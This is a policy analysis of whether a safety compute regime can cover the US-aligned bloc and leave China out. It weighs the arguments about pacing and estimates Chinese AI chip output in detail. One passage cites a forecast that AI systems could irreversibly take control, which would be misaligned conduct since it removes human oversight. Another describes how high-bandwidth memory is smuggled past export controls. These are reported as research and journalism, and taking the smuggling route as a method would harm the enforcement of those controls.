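# Whether a safety compute regime must cover China while Chinese chip output stays small

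## What a safety compute regime is and whom it could cover

A safety compute regime is a set of rules that uses control or knowledge of AI chips to make developers report, test, slow or stop risky AI development. Compute is the processing that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it. Most of the world's compute is held by the United States and the states that cooperate with it in hosting, supplying or regulating AI chips (the US-aligned bloc). China makes few AI chips. A regime that covered the bloc but not China (a bloc regime) would therefore reach most of the world's compute. Whether that is enough became pressing in September 2026, when the heads of the largest American AI companies called for slower development while the US Treasury Secretary maintained that China made a pause impossible.

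In July, 1,386 employees of companies building the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause at a public event on September 8. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a brief for talks between the two governments by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed within about an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI soon after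 noon and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening.

Bessent spoke before the companies did, and about something slightly different. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) asked for pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, and denied that this meant halting training or technical progress. But Amodei accepted much of Bessent's premise about China. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led, because past that point unpaced Chinese projects would pull ahead. Beijing showed no interest in slowing either. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the appeal "fearmongering", though Singer suspects that this reaction owed more to geopolitics than to any settled view and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behavior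 in their own models.

The American position also softened slightly. By September 16 Bessent was willing to discuss shared risks with China, as Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026). In November he described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange practices for testing models and communicate about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow anything, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

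### Training, chips and how to count them

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the developer's computers feed the model pieces of text called tokens, have it predict the next one, measure the error and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program.

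All of this is arithmetic, and one can count it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication or one addition. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. (Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and then only that fraction enters the sum.)

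AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is now the standard for comparing other chips, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision usually used in training. Training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, 16,000 H100s need about seventy days for a run the size of Llama 3.1's.

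Memory matters because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory chips stacked in layers right beside the processor, so that data reaches it fast enough to keep it busy. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of HBM. The parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes in their usual format, so holding them takes eleven H100s, and the links between chips become as important as the chips. HBM matters even more when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read the parameters again for each step of the answer. China is shorter of HBM than of any other component.

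Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. They divide a chip's peak processing rate by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. The conversion is convenient but crude. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market to fit under American export limits of the time, has only about 0.15 of an H100's processing power, but its memory delivers data roughly a fifth faster. Its H100e figure therefore considerably understates how well it runs finished models. A total in H100e also doesn't show whether the chips can work together. A million gaming processors scattered across private homes would add up to a large total, but they would be very poorly suited to training a frontier model. A safety regime needs to focus on frontier-relevant compute, meaning chips numerous, fast and well connected enough to help build or run models at or near the best existing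 level.

### Why chips are a point of control

Developers need data, algorithms and compute, but anyone can copy data and algorithms, so governments have no good way to control them. The standard case for governing AI through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues. Others had suggested parts of the idea before, but most later proposals start from the four properties this paper sets out. Large concentrations of chips are detectable, because they fill buildings and draw as much power as a town. Chips are also countable, and they are excludable, meaning that a government can deny them to a buyer, which it cannot do with a published method. Finally, few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and SK Hynix,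 Samsung and Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The bloc has firmer control over the best finished chips than over the inputs used to make them. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) points out that wafers, specialized gases and other inputs come from a handful of countries, including China, and gives this as one reason compute governance ends up being international.

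Regulators can also know where chips are without knowing how they are being used. Bernabei and colleagues discuss firmware (software built into the chip) that could record whether a training run had passed a set amount of compute, or keep snapshots of the model's parameters, without exposing the training data. They treat this technology as a future possibility, and two years later Singer still called the science of verification "nascent". A regime that relies on counting chips and inspecting data centers can therefore start sooner than one that relies on such firmware.

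### Three kinds of regime

The rules that people propose under this heading ask very different things of developers, and the case for including China differs accordingly.

The mildest regimes impose reporting and testing duties. A developer whose model is trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a training threshold, must notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities and disclose serious incidents, but may otherwise proceed. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and attaches extra duties to it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Bernabei and colleagues give both figures as operations per second, but both are totals for a whole training run. The order also required owners to report any computing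 cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Reporting and testing duties need not mention compute. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, as the Center for American Progress notes.

Limits on pace go further because they delay the developer. Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before it lets a new frontier model help build its successors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, and the gap is some indication of how much delay a company will accept while its competitors accept none. This rule limits time, but a pace limit can also restrict compute. Leicht asks whether the industry's standard should concern what models can do, how companies allocate computing power, or how they divide resources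 between serving current models and developing new ones. A cap on the compute used to develop new models would be a safety compute regime in the full sense.

The most demanding kind is a halt, which bans training any model with more than a stated amount of compute until governments agree that doing so is safe. The nearest equivalent in American politics is Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which Berkowitz describes as the more extreme alternative to what the companies want. A draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published in 2025 sets a specific limit and would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

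The compute threshold determines how many chips a regime has to monitor. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100s a hundred days at 40% of their peak rate. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2,900 H100s over the same period, and a run of 10^24 would take 290. A government could hardly miss a site with 29,000 of these chips, but 290 would fit in a modest server room. A strict halt therefore has to cover much smaller holdings of chips than a reporting rule for the largest runs.

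Much of the September dispute looks different once these kinds are distinguished. Bessent was rejecting a halt, while Amodei was proposing limits on pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. The essay offers five principles for legislation. Three of them (risk assessments, testing with audits, and evaluators embedded in the company) belong with reporting and testing. The other two, speed limits on self-improvement and pacing the frontier, are limits on pace. A person could consistently hold that China's absence is tolerable for the first three but would defeat the last two.

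### How export controls differ

American export controls also work through chips, but they deny foreign buyers chips, or the machines that make them, without imposing safety duties on anyone. The controls let an American company with 100,000 H100s train whatever it likes, and they don't require a Chinese company that obtains chips despite them to test its models or report on them.

Export controls and a safety compute regime still affect each other. The controls shrink the amount of compute outside a bloc regime, and the sales records that help enforce them would also help safety inspectors. But the Center for American Progress records Beijing's complaint that the controls are an attempt to hold back Chinese development, and a government that believes this will be slow to accept inspectors from the countries that impose them. Even friendly governments have had similar suspicions. Bernabei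 and colleagues report that France's AI Commission objected that Biden's order would reinforce American dominance by slowing foreign AI, although the order's main requirement for developers was reporting. Amodei keeps the two policies separate, and wants Washington to seek safety coordination with China while maintaining its chip controls.

The US government has also used export controls, a tool for denying technology to foreigners, to restrict an American release. According to the Center for American Progress, in 2026 it applied them to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and took the models off the market for weeks.

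### What "covering most compute" can mean

Supporters of a bloc regime can say that it would cover most of the world's compute. That claim has at least three meanings, and the share covered can differ widely depending on which is used.

A regime's coverage may refer to the share of a year's AI chip production, weighted by processing power, that comes from firms under its rules. It may refer to the share of chips in use that the regime covers. Those chips have accumulated over several years, and the share depends on who bought, rented or smuggled them as well as on who made them. Or it may refer to what share of the organizations able to build a frontier model are bound by the regime.

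A regime's coverage depends on what is measured, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China makes 4% of the AI compute produced in a year, but its companies use 12% of the compute in operation because they also import chips and rent them abroad. Suppose also that 3 of the world's 10 capable developers are Chinese. A regime without China then covers 96% of production, 88% of compute in use and 70% of developers. If a frontier training run uses 3% of the compute in operation for a few months, the 12% outside the regime is more than enough for one.

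A chip and the company using it may also fall under different governments. If a Chinese developer rents a data center in Southeast Asia, a bloc regime could inspect the chips, but the developer remains uncovered, meaning that it can build near-frontier models and the regime does not bind it. Whether the rules apply to its training run depends on what the data center's operator must find out and report. Biden's order was meant to close this gap with know-your-customer checks, which would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign clients training models on their machines.

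The share of developers is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires judging who could build a frontier model if they tried. It may also matter most. Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects from a pacing agreement, "we still face almost as much risk". The warning was about holdouts in the American industry, but the same reasoning applies to holdouts in any country.

American practice already leaves Chinese developers out to some extent. The Center for American Progress describes a nonpublic framework under which the Trump administration in effect licenses new frontier models. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. As of September 2026, American developers faced more restrictions on releasing a model in the United States than Chinese developers did.

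## The argument that covering the US-aligned bloc is enough

The case for leaving China out starts from how few AI chips China makes. Authors who make this case rarely write down every step from that fact to the conclusion that Chinese developers can safely stay outside the rules. The full argument has five premises.

1. China's output of AI chips stays small for as long as the regime has to work.
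2. The compute that Chinese developers can use therefore stays small too.
3. A developer with a small share of the world's compute cannot build a frontier model, or builds one late.
4. The compute needed for a dangerous capability does not fall so fast that it comes within such a developer's reach too soon.
5. A developer who is behind does not defeat the regime.

If all five hold, a bloc regime is enough. If one fails, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs some other support.

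The "therefore" in premise 2 needs scrutiny because Chinese developers also use chips made outside China. According to an analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much processing power in 2026 as Nvidia. Yet RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put China's share of compute at 12% and America's at 77%, which gives China about 16% as much as America. The 4% and 16% figures measure different things in different years, but the difference is large enough to matter.

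Premise 3 is about rank, while premise 4 is about an absolute quantity. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* supports premise 3 by pointing out that if a new training method benefits everyone equally, a developer with a tenth of the compute still has a tenth of the compute. This doesn't support premise 4. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a Chinese developer has enough chips for 10^25, and the requirement halves every year. In a little over three years, the Chinese developer can build it without any new chips. American developers will still have ten times the compute, and presumably much better models, but the dangerous capability will exist outside the regime.

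Few authors rely on all five premises. Analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) rely heavily on premise 3. They expect the capability gap between the US and China to widen because more compute allows more experiments, which produce the methods that improve the next models. RAND is more cautious about predicting a wider gap in models. It notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still have enough to train them. On this view, China's shortage mainly limits how widely it can use AI and how many approaches it can try.

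### Parrack's nine-to-one advantage

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an essay published in October by the research organization Forethought, gives the fullest version of this argument. Parrack takes the safety reasons for pacing as given and asks whether the United States can pace without giving up too much in its rivalry with China. Pacing here might mean capping the compute that companies use for research and development while they continue to sell access to their models.

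Two of Parrack's arguments have little to do with chips. Parrack argues that haste also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might therefore lose no time overall. Parrack also argues that a slower pace would give American companies time to protect their work, and calls the American lead illusory as long as China can take much of it by stealing models and research secrets or by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

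The main argument compares the American leads in research and compute. American developers are a few months ahead in research, while Parrack puts the United States years ahead in compute, with about nine times as much as China. But developers compete individually, and a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times faster if the two had equally capable models. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because research parallelizes imperfectly. Researchers learn less from ten experiments run at once than from ten run in sequence, where they can use the results of each to design the next.

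A power law is the usual way to put a number on this. Research speed grows as compute raised to some exponent, normally between 0 and 1. At 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed; at 0, it changes nothing. An exponent of one half means taking the square root, and the square root of 3.5 is 1.87, which matches Parrack's figure. Other exponents give quite different results:

| Exponent | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute (Chinese developer = 1) | Speed left after cutting research compute to the Chinese level (own full speed = 100%) |
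|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 29% |

The exponent should rise as AI systems take over more of the research. Extra compute lets human researchers run more experiments, and once AI systems do the research, it also adds researchers. Suppose speed depends on labor and experiments, each with an exponent of one half, and effective labor grows only with the square root of the number of AI researchers working in parallel. Compute then contributes 0.5 to the exponent through experiments and 0.25 through labor, for a total of 0.75, and the American developer works about 2.6 times as fast. Parrack likewise expects extra compute to increase speed more as AI improves.

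The amount of compute needed to match China's research speed doesn't depend on the exponent. An American developer with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart can match it using 29% of its own compute, even if the Chinese developer uses everything it has for research. Parrack suggests that the American developer could instead use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese developer, which would take 57% of its total, and put the rest into safety and security. At an exponent of one half, it would still do research 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese developer.

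The exponent does determine how much this advantage lets American developers slow down without shrinking their lead. If the exponent is one half, a developer that cuts its research compute to the Chinese level runs at 53% of its full speed, and any deeper cut starts to use up the lead. Parrack's numbers therefore support a limit on pace that roughly halves the speed of American research, but not an open-ended halt.

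Parrack also has a fallback in case faster research never materializes. If American and Chinese models stayed about equally good, the United States could still run nine times as many of them, as workers in the economy and the military. Should China put half its compute into research, the ratio would rise to 17. Of China's one unit of compute, half would remain for other uses, while the United States could match the half unit spent on research and keep 8.5 of its nine. (That holds if American developers match the Chinese effort between them. If four companies each matched all of it separately, the ratio would be 14.)

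This fallback doesn't need premises 3 and 4, since it works even if China has frontier models, so it depends even more on premises 1 and 2. In place of premise 5, Parrack relies on having several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China fields. Outnumbering the attackers is a reasonable defense against a deliberate attack, but a weaker one against a Chinese developer losing control of its own model, which is the kind of accident a safety regime exists to prevent.

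### Pooling, chip sales and a lost lead

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail while the United States slows down, and the United States might accidentally let China pull ahead. Other authors' figures help estimate how much damage each would do.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, examined what would happen if China pooled its chips. Its *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and projects that those shares will last through 2027. Each country's chips were split among companies. Google held about 15% of world compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and China's DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's, into one national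 project. American chips stay split among companies, and the leading company has 15 to 20% of the world's chips by then.

The American leader would then have 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the pooled Chinese project. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader's research would run only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, which leaves far less room for pacing than Parrack's 1.9. Pooling is less threatening if the US has nine times China's compute, the ratio Parrack uses, instead of five times. With the American share still at 75%, China would have about 8% of world compute, and a project that pooled two-thirds of that would have roughly a third of the American leader's compute, so the objection weakens Parrack's case but doesn't overturn it.

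AI Futures Project also considers whether China could make up in talent what it lacks in chips. In the group's model, a thousandfold increase in research labor with no extra compute makes progress only 25 times faster, so the group concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would hardly matter. The model supports this conclusion less than it seems to. A 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase implies an exponent of about 0.47. If that exponent held throughout, four times the talent would make research 1.9 times faster, as much as Parrack's whole compute advantage. The argument therefore depends heavily on the group's other reply, that China may have no such talent advantage because American companies recruit from all over the world.

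The objection about export controls is more serious. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* discusses it using the Institute for Progress's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips, only about twice as much.

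These ratios cover only new chips, but when the stock grows this fast, the ratio of total chips in use follows within a few years. If the national ratio fell from nine to two and each country divided its compute among developers as before, Parrack's per-developer ratio would fall from 3.5 to about 0.8. The leading Chinese developer would then have more compute than its American counterpart, even if Chinese factories could make no more chips than before. Premise 2 therefore depends on American trade policy as well as on Chinese industry.

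AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) answers the third objection by suggesting that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. A cap on research compute suits this plan because companies keep their chips and need only reassign them. But Washington would have to notice the threat in time. Anyone can test a Chinese model whose parameters are public, but Anthropic reports that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

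### What safety rules cost

Alexander mainly discusses regulation lighter than a cap on research. The American bills he has in mind, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, refrain from punishing whistleblowers, test models for the ability to cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

He based his cost estimate on two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, whose annual budgets he put at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay mattered more, and suggested 1%. He added another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits and location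 tracking for chips. With the total at 2%, an American developer able to train a model ten times as large as China's best could instead train one about 9.8 times as large.

The estimate is rough, but the argument holds even if the error is large. Alexander supposes that each rule might really add 10% to the cost of a training run, and that there might be ten such rules. Together they would double the cost, which would still leave a fivefold advantage.

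The argument does not carry over to limits on pace, which take far more compute away from improving capabilities. One option in AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Parrack's American developer has 3.5 units of compute to a Chinese developer's one, so its 5% would be 0.175 units. A Chinese developer that put half its compute into research would have 0.5, almost three times as much. Even if the safety research advanced capabilities as much as another 5% would, as the group assumes in its modeling, the Chinese developer would stay ahead in research compute. A rule this strict uses up the American lead, so the group estimates that the United States could sustain it alone for only about a year.

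Alexander relies on the first three premises. He writes that the American compute advantage "carries over" to models, and he equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Others estimated shorter leads in 2026. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" in May, and AI Futures Project put it at four to eight months in August. A compute advantage evidently gives a shorter lead than he supposed, though it does give some lead. He also expects premise 1 to stop holding sometime in the 2030s, when China solves its chip shortage, and he accepts that the Chinese threat would then be a relevant reply to proposals for strong safety rules.

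### The lead as a goal of policy

Anthropic accepts premise 1 and treats the next two as goals for Washington. Its paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking machines, cut off smuggling and the use of American chips in foreign data centers, and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Washington has left these gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

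China's chip industry is weak in both scenarios. What separates them is access to American chips and American models, so on Anthropic's own account a small Chinese output does not guarantee a late Chinese model. (Anthropic competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict, which is a reason for caution about its remedies. But it has no obvious commercial motive for admitting how close those companies are.)

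Anthropic also argues that a long lead makes safety talks with China more likely to succeed. The United States would have more influence over Chinese practice if it were well ahead, whereas a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. If this is right, a bloc regime could be a step toward a wider one.

An analysis in Lawfare reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing what each side expects to gain from racing. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth -100, a country with a 90% chance of winning expects to gain 80 by racing on. At even odds it expects to gain nothing and runs a much larger risk of ruin, so two cautious governments have the most reason to stop when they are evenly matched. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently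 second. Chinese reactions to the September proposals fit that prediction. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times, reports that some experts saw both the American calls to slow down and the refusals as ways of containing China.

These claims are partly about different governments. A long American lead gives China more reason to want a deal, but it gives the United States less reason to offer one that China could accept. The dialogue the two governments opened in 2026 can't settle the matter, because American models were some months ahead when it began, which is neither parity nor the lead of a year or two that Anthropic has in mind.

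### Affordable restraint and sufficient coverage

Most of these authors argue that the United States can exercise some restraint and still stay ahead of China. This is weaker than claiming that China need never be covered. It can be tested by comparing American developers with Chinese ones, but showing that a bloc regime is enough requires adding up the danger from everybody, including developers outside the rules, and showing that the total is tolerable.

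AI Futures Project gives an example, with illustrative numbers, in which regulation by the United States alone is well worth having but far from enough. If AI development proceeds at full speed from full automation of coding to superiority over top human experts, there is a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take control. US regulation alone lowers that chance to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. The group would prefer an international agreement, which it thinks could provide years, and possibly decades, of extra time.

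Amodei's plan is similar. Its first step places outside evaluators inside AI companies, its second has companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and its third seeks coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step is a bloc regime. Amodei does not present it as the last step, though he warns that some steps may be much harder than others. Despite its confident title, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls for getting serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) comes closer to treating the bloc as the natural scope for a regime. It proposes that democracies share standards for transparency and incident reporting and set the pace of AI development together. However, its common standards are reporting duties, which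 give a country outside the bloc little chance to overtake those inside it.

One argument would show that covering the US-aligned bloc is sufficient as well as affordable. Some American officials and companies say that Chinese developers advance by training on the outputs of American models. The newsletter post *America First*, from the summer of 2026, concludes that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American developers slows Chinese ones too, without any treaty. Premise 5 would then hold, because the developer outside the regime would slow down when the developers inside it did. AI Futures Project accepts part of this argument, and lists fewer models to distill and fewer methods to steal among the benefits of pacing American development.

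*America First* calls the idea speculation and points out that Chinese developers have invented techniques that American developers now use. Followers who can also invent would slow down less than their leaders and could eventually pass them. How much less depends on the proportion of a new Chinese model's capabilities that derives from American models, which the post asks researchers to measure.

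## How many AI chips China makes and could make by 2030

The premise that China's AI chip output stays small holds comfortably for 2026 and probably for 2028. Whether it holds for 2030 depends on how fast Chinese companies learn to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the component China is shortest of.

### From memory wafers to H100-equivalents

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's 2026 model of production at Huawei, which makes most of China's AI chips. The model starts with wafers, the silicon discs that factories print circuits on and then cut into chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch adds a tenth as much for a smaller company, XMC. It assumes that Huawei gets all of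 XMC's HBM and 75% of CXMT's in 2026, with the CXMT share falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so a wafer that CXMT starts in August 2026 adds nothing to that year's output. The delay matters a lot because production is growing so fast. Allowing for it, and treating 30,000 wafers as the year-end rate instead of the average, cuts Epoch's 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

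Many of the finished HBM stacks then fail. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that CXMT would begin making HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. SK Hynix gets about 70%. The difference in skill may be smaller than the difference in yield. If a stack has eight layers and one bad layer ruins it, a 25% yield means that each layer succeeds 84% of the time, and a 70% yield means 96%. Modest improvements at each layer could therefore almost triple CXMT's usable memory from the same wafers.

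Dividing the usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the amount in each chip gives the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, its best chip of 2026, comes in a version with four 24-gigabyte HBM stacks. Epoch estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 chips of this version in 2026, which implies roughly 960,000 working stacks.

The last step converts chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). An Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e, less than the older Ascend 910C's 0.76 or so, because Huawei gave the 950 much smaller processor dies. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, and Huawei now depends on Chinese factories to make them, whereas TSMC made many of the 910C's dies.

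Chinese HBM supports only a small part of Huawei's production, so Epoch estimates the other sources of memory separately. The unit figures below are Epoch's, and multiplying them by the two conversion rates gives the last column.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
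| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's estimated total is 1.5 million chips, with the combined computing power of about 870,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch's median estimate is 880,000. By the same method, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's by computing power, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each is on average nearly seven times as powerful. The ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei raise that figure to only 6%.

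Chips with foreign memory provide more than two-fifths of Huawei's processing power in this table, and most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model, and Epoch calls them highly speculative. It inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, which it converted into gigabytes at an assumed price.

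The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping memory under its own brand without naming the source. If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM appeared this year, Huawei's output would fall to about 3.3% of Nvidia's.

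### A shortage of memory

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory has already raised the price of Huawei's AI chips. In September, Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that a 950DT card cost more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than Huawei had quoted two months earlier. Epoch had assumed a price of about $20,000. At that price, Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much processing per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory speed per dollar. At $37,000, the B300 offers about 6.3 times as much processing per dollar and 1.9 times as much memory speed per dollar.

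Chinese chipmakers fill part of the gap with smuggled memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) summarizes an investigation by The Information into one route. American rules ban the export of HBM on its own, but the limits on a packaged chip depend on its processor. Smugglers therefore have packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to be useful in a data center. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw away the processors. Many stacks crack or warp during removal. A broker in Shenzhen said one HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit means a stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000.

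The investigation relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes, so it shows that smuggling happens but not how much memory gets through. It is consistent with other signs that Chinese memory supply remains inadequate. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

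That admission matters because Huawei has moved up the launch of the 960DT. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the launch date as the first quarter of 2027, which Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) describes as three quarters earlier than planned. Peddie also reports that Huawei admits supply can't keep up with demand. The earlier launch lets Huawei put its memory in a better chip, but it doesn't increase the amount of memory Huawei has.

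### Processor dies and finished chips

Some estimates of Chinese capacity are much larger because they count processor dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. According to the study, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used its advanced capacity only for Huawei's AI processors.

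The arithmetic is plausible. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. If 40% of them work, 60,000 wafers a month would produce about 23 million working dies a year.

A finished 910C combines two processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without which the dies can't run an AI model at a useful speed. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs if it had unlimited HBM. They also noted that Beijing, in its trade talks with Washington, had asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or to better machines for printing circuits.

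Stockpiles hid this shortage for two years. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC despite American controls, and Chinese companies bought 13 million HBM stacks before the controls on memory took effect. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month after the memory controls were announced and before they were enforced.

Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign memory Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026, and fewer than in 2025. Epoch now expects 1.5 million, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR. Huawei designed it around slower memory, apparently similar to the kind used in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. SemiAnalysis had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei therefore uses the 950PR mainly to process the user's request, which takes a lot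 of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic, and leaves generating the answer to chips with HBM.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. The paper bases its forecast on the number of finished chips. McGuire first assumes a deliberately generous 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's processing power would then fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With half as many chips each year, it would start below 3% and reach 1% by 2027. The percentages fall because Nvidia's output rises faster than Huawei's.

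McGuire's generous case was about right for 2025. Both SemiAnalysis and Epoch put Huawei's production that year at about 800,000 chips, and Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department had put that year's production at only about 200,000. Even an underestimate that large makes little difference to Huawei's share of processing power, because its chips are so much weaker than Nvidia's.

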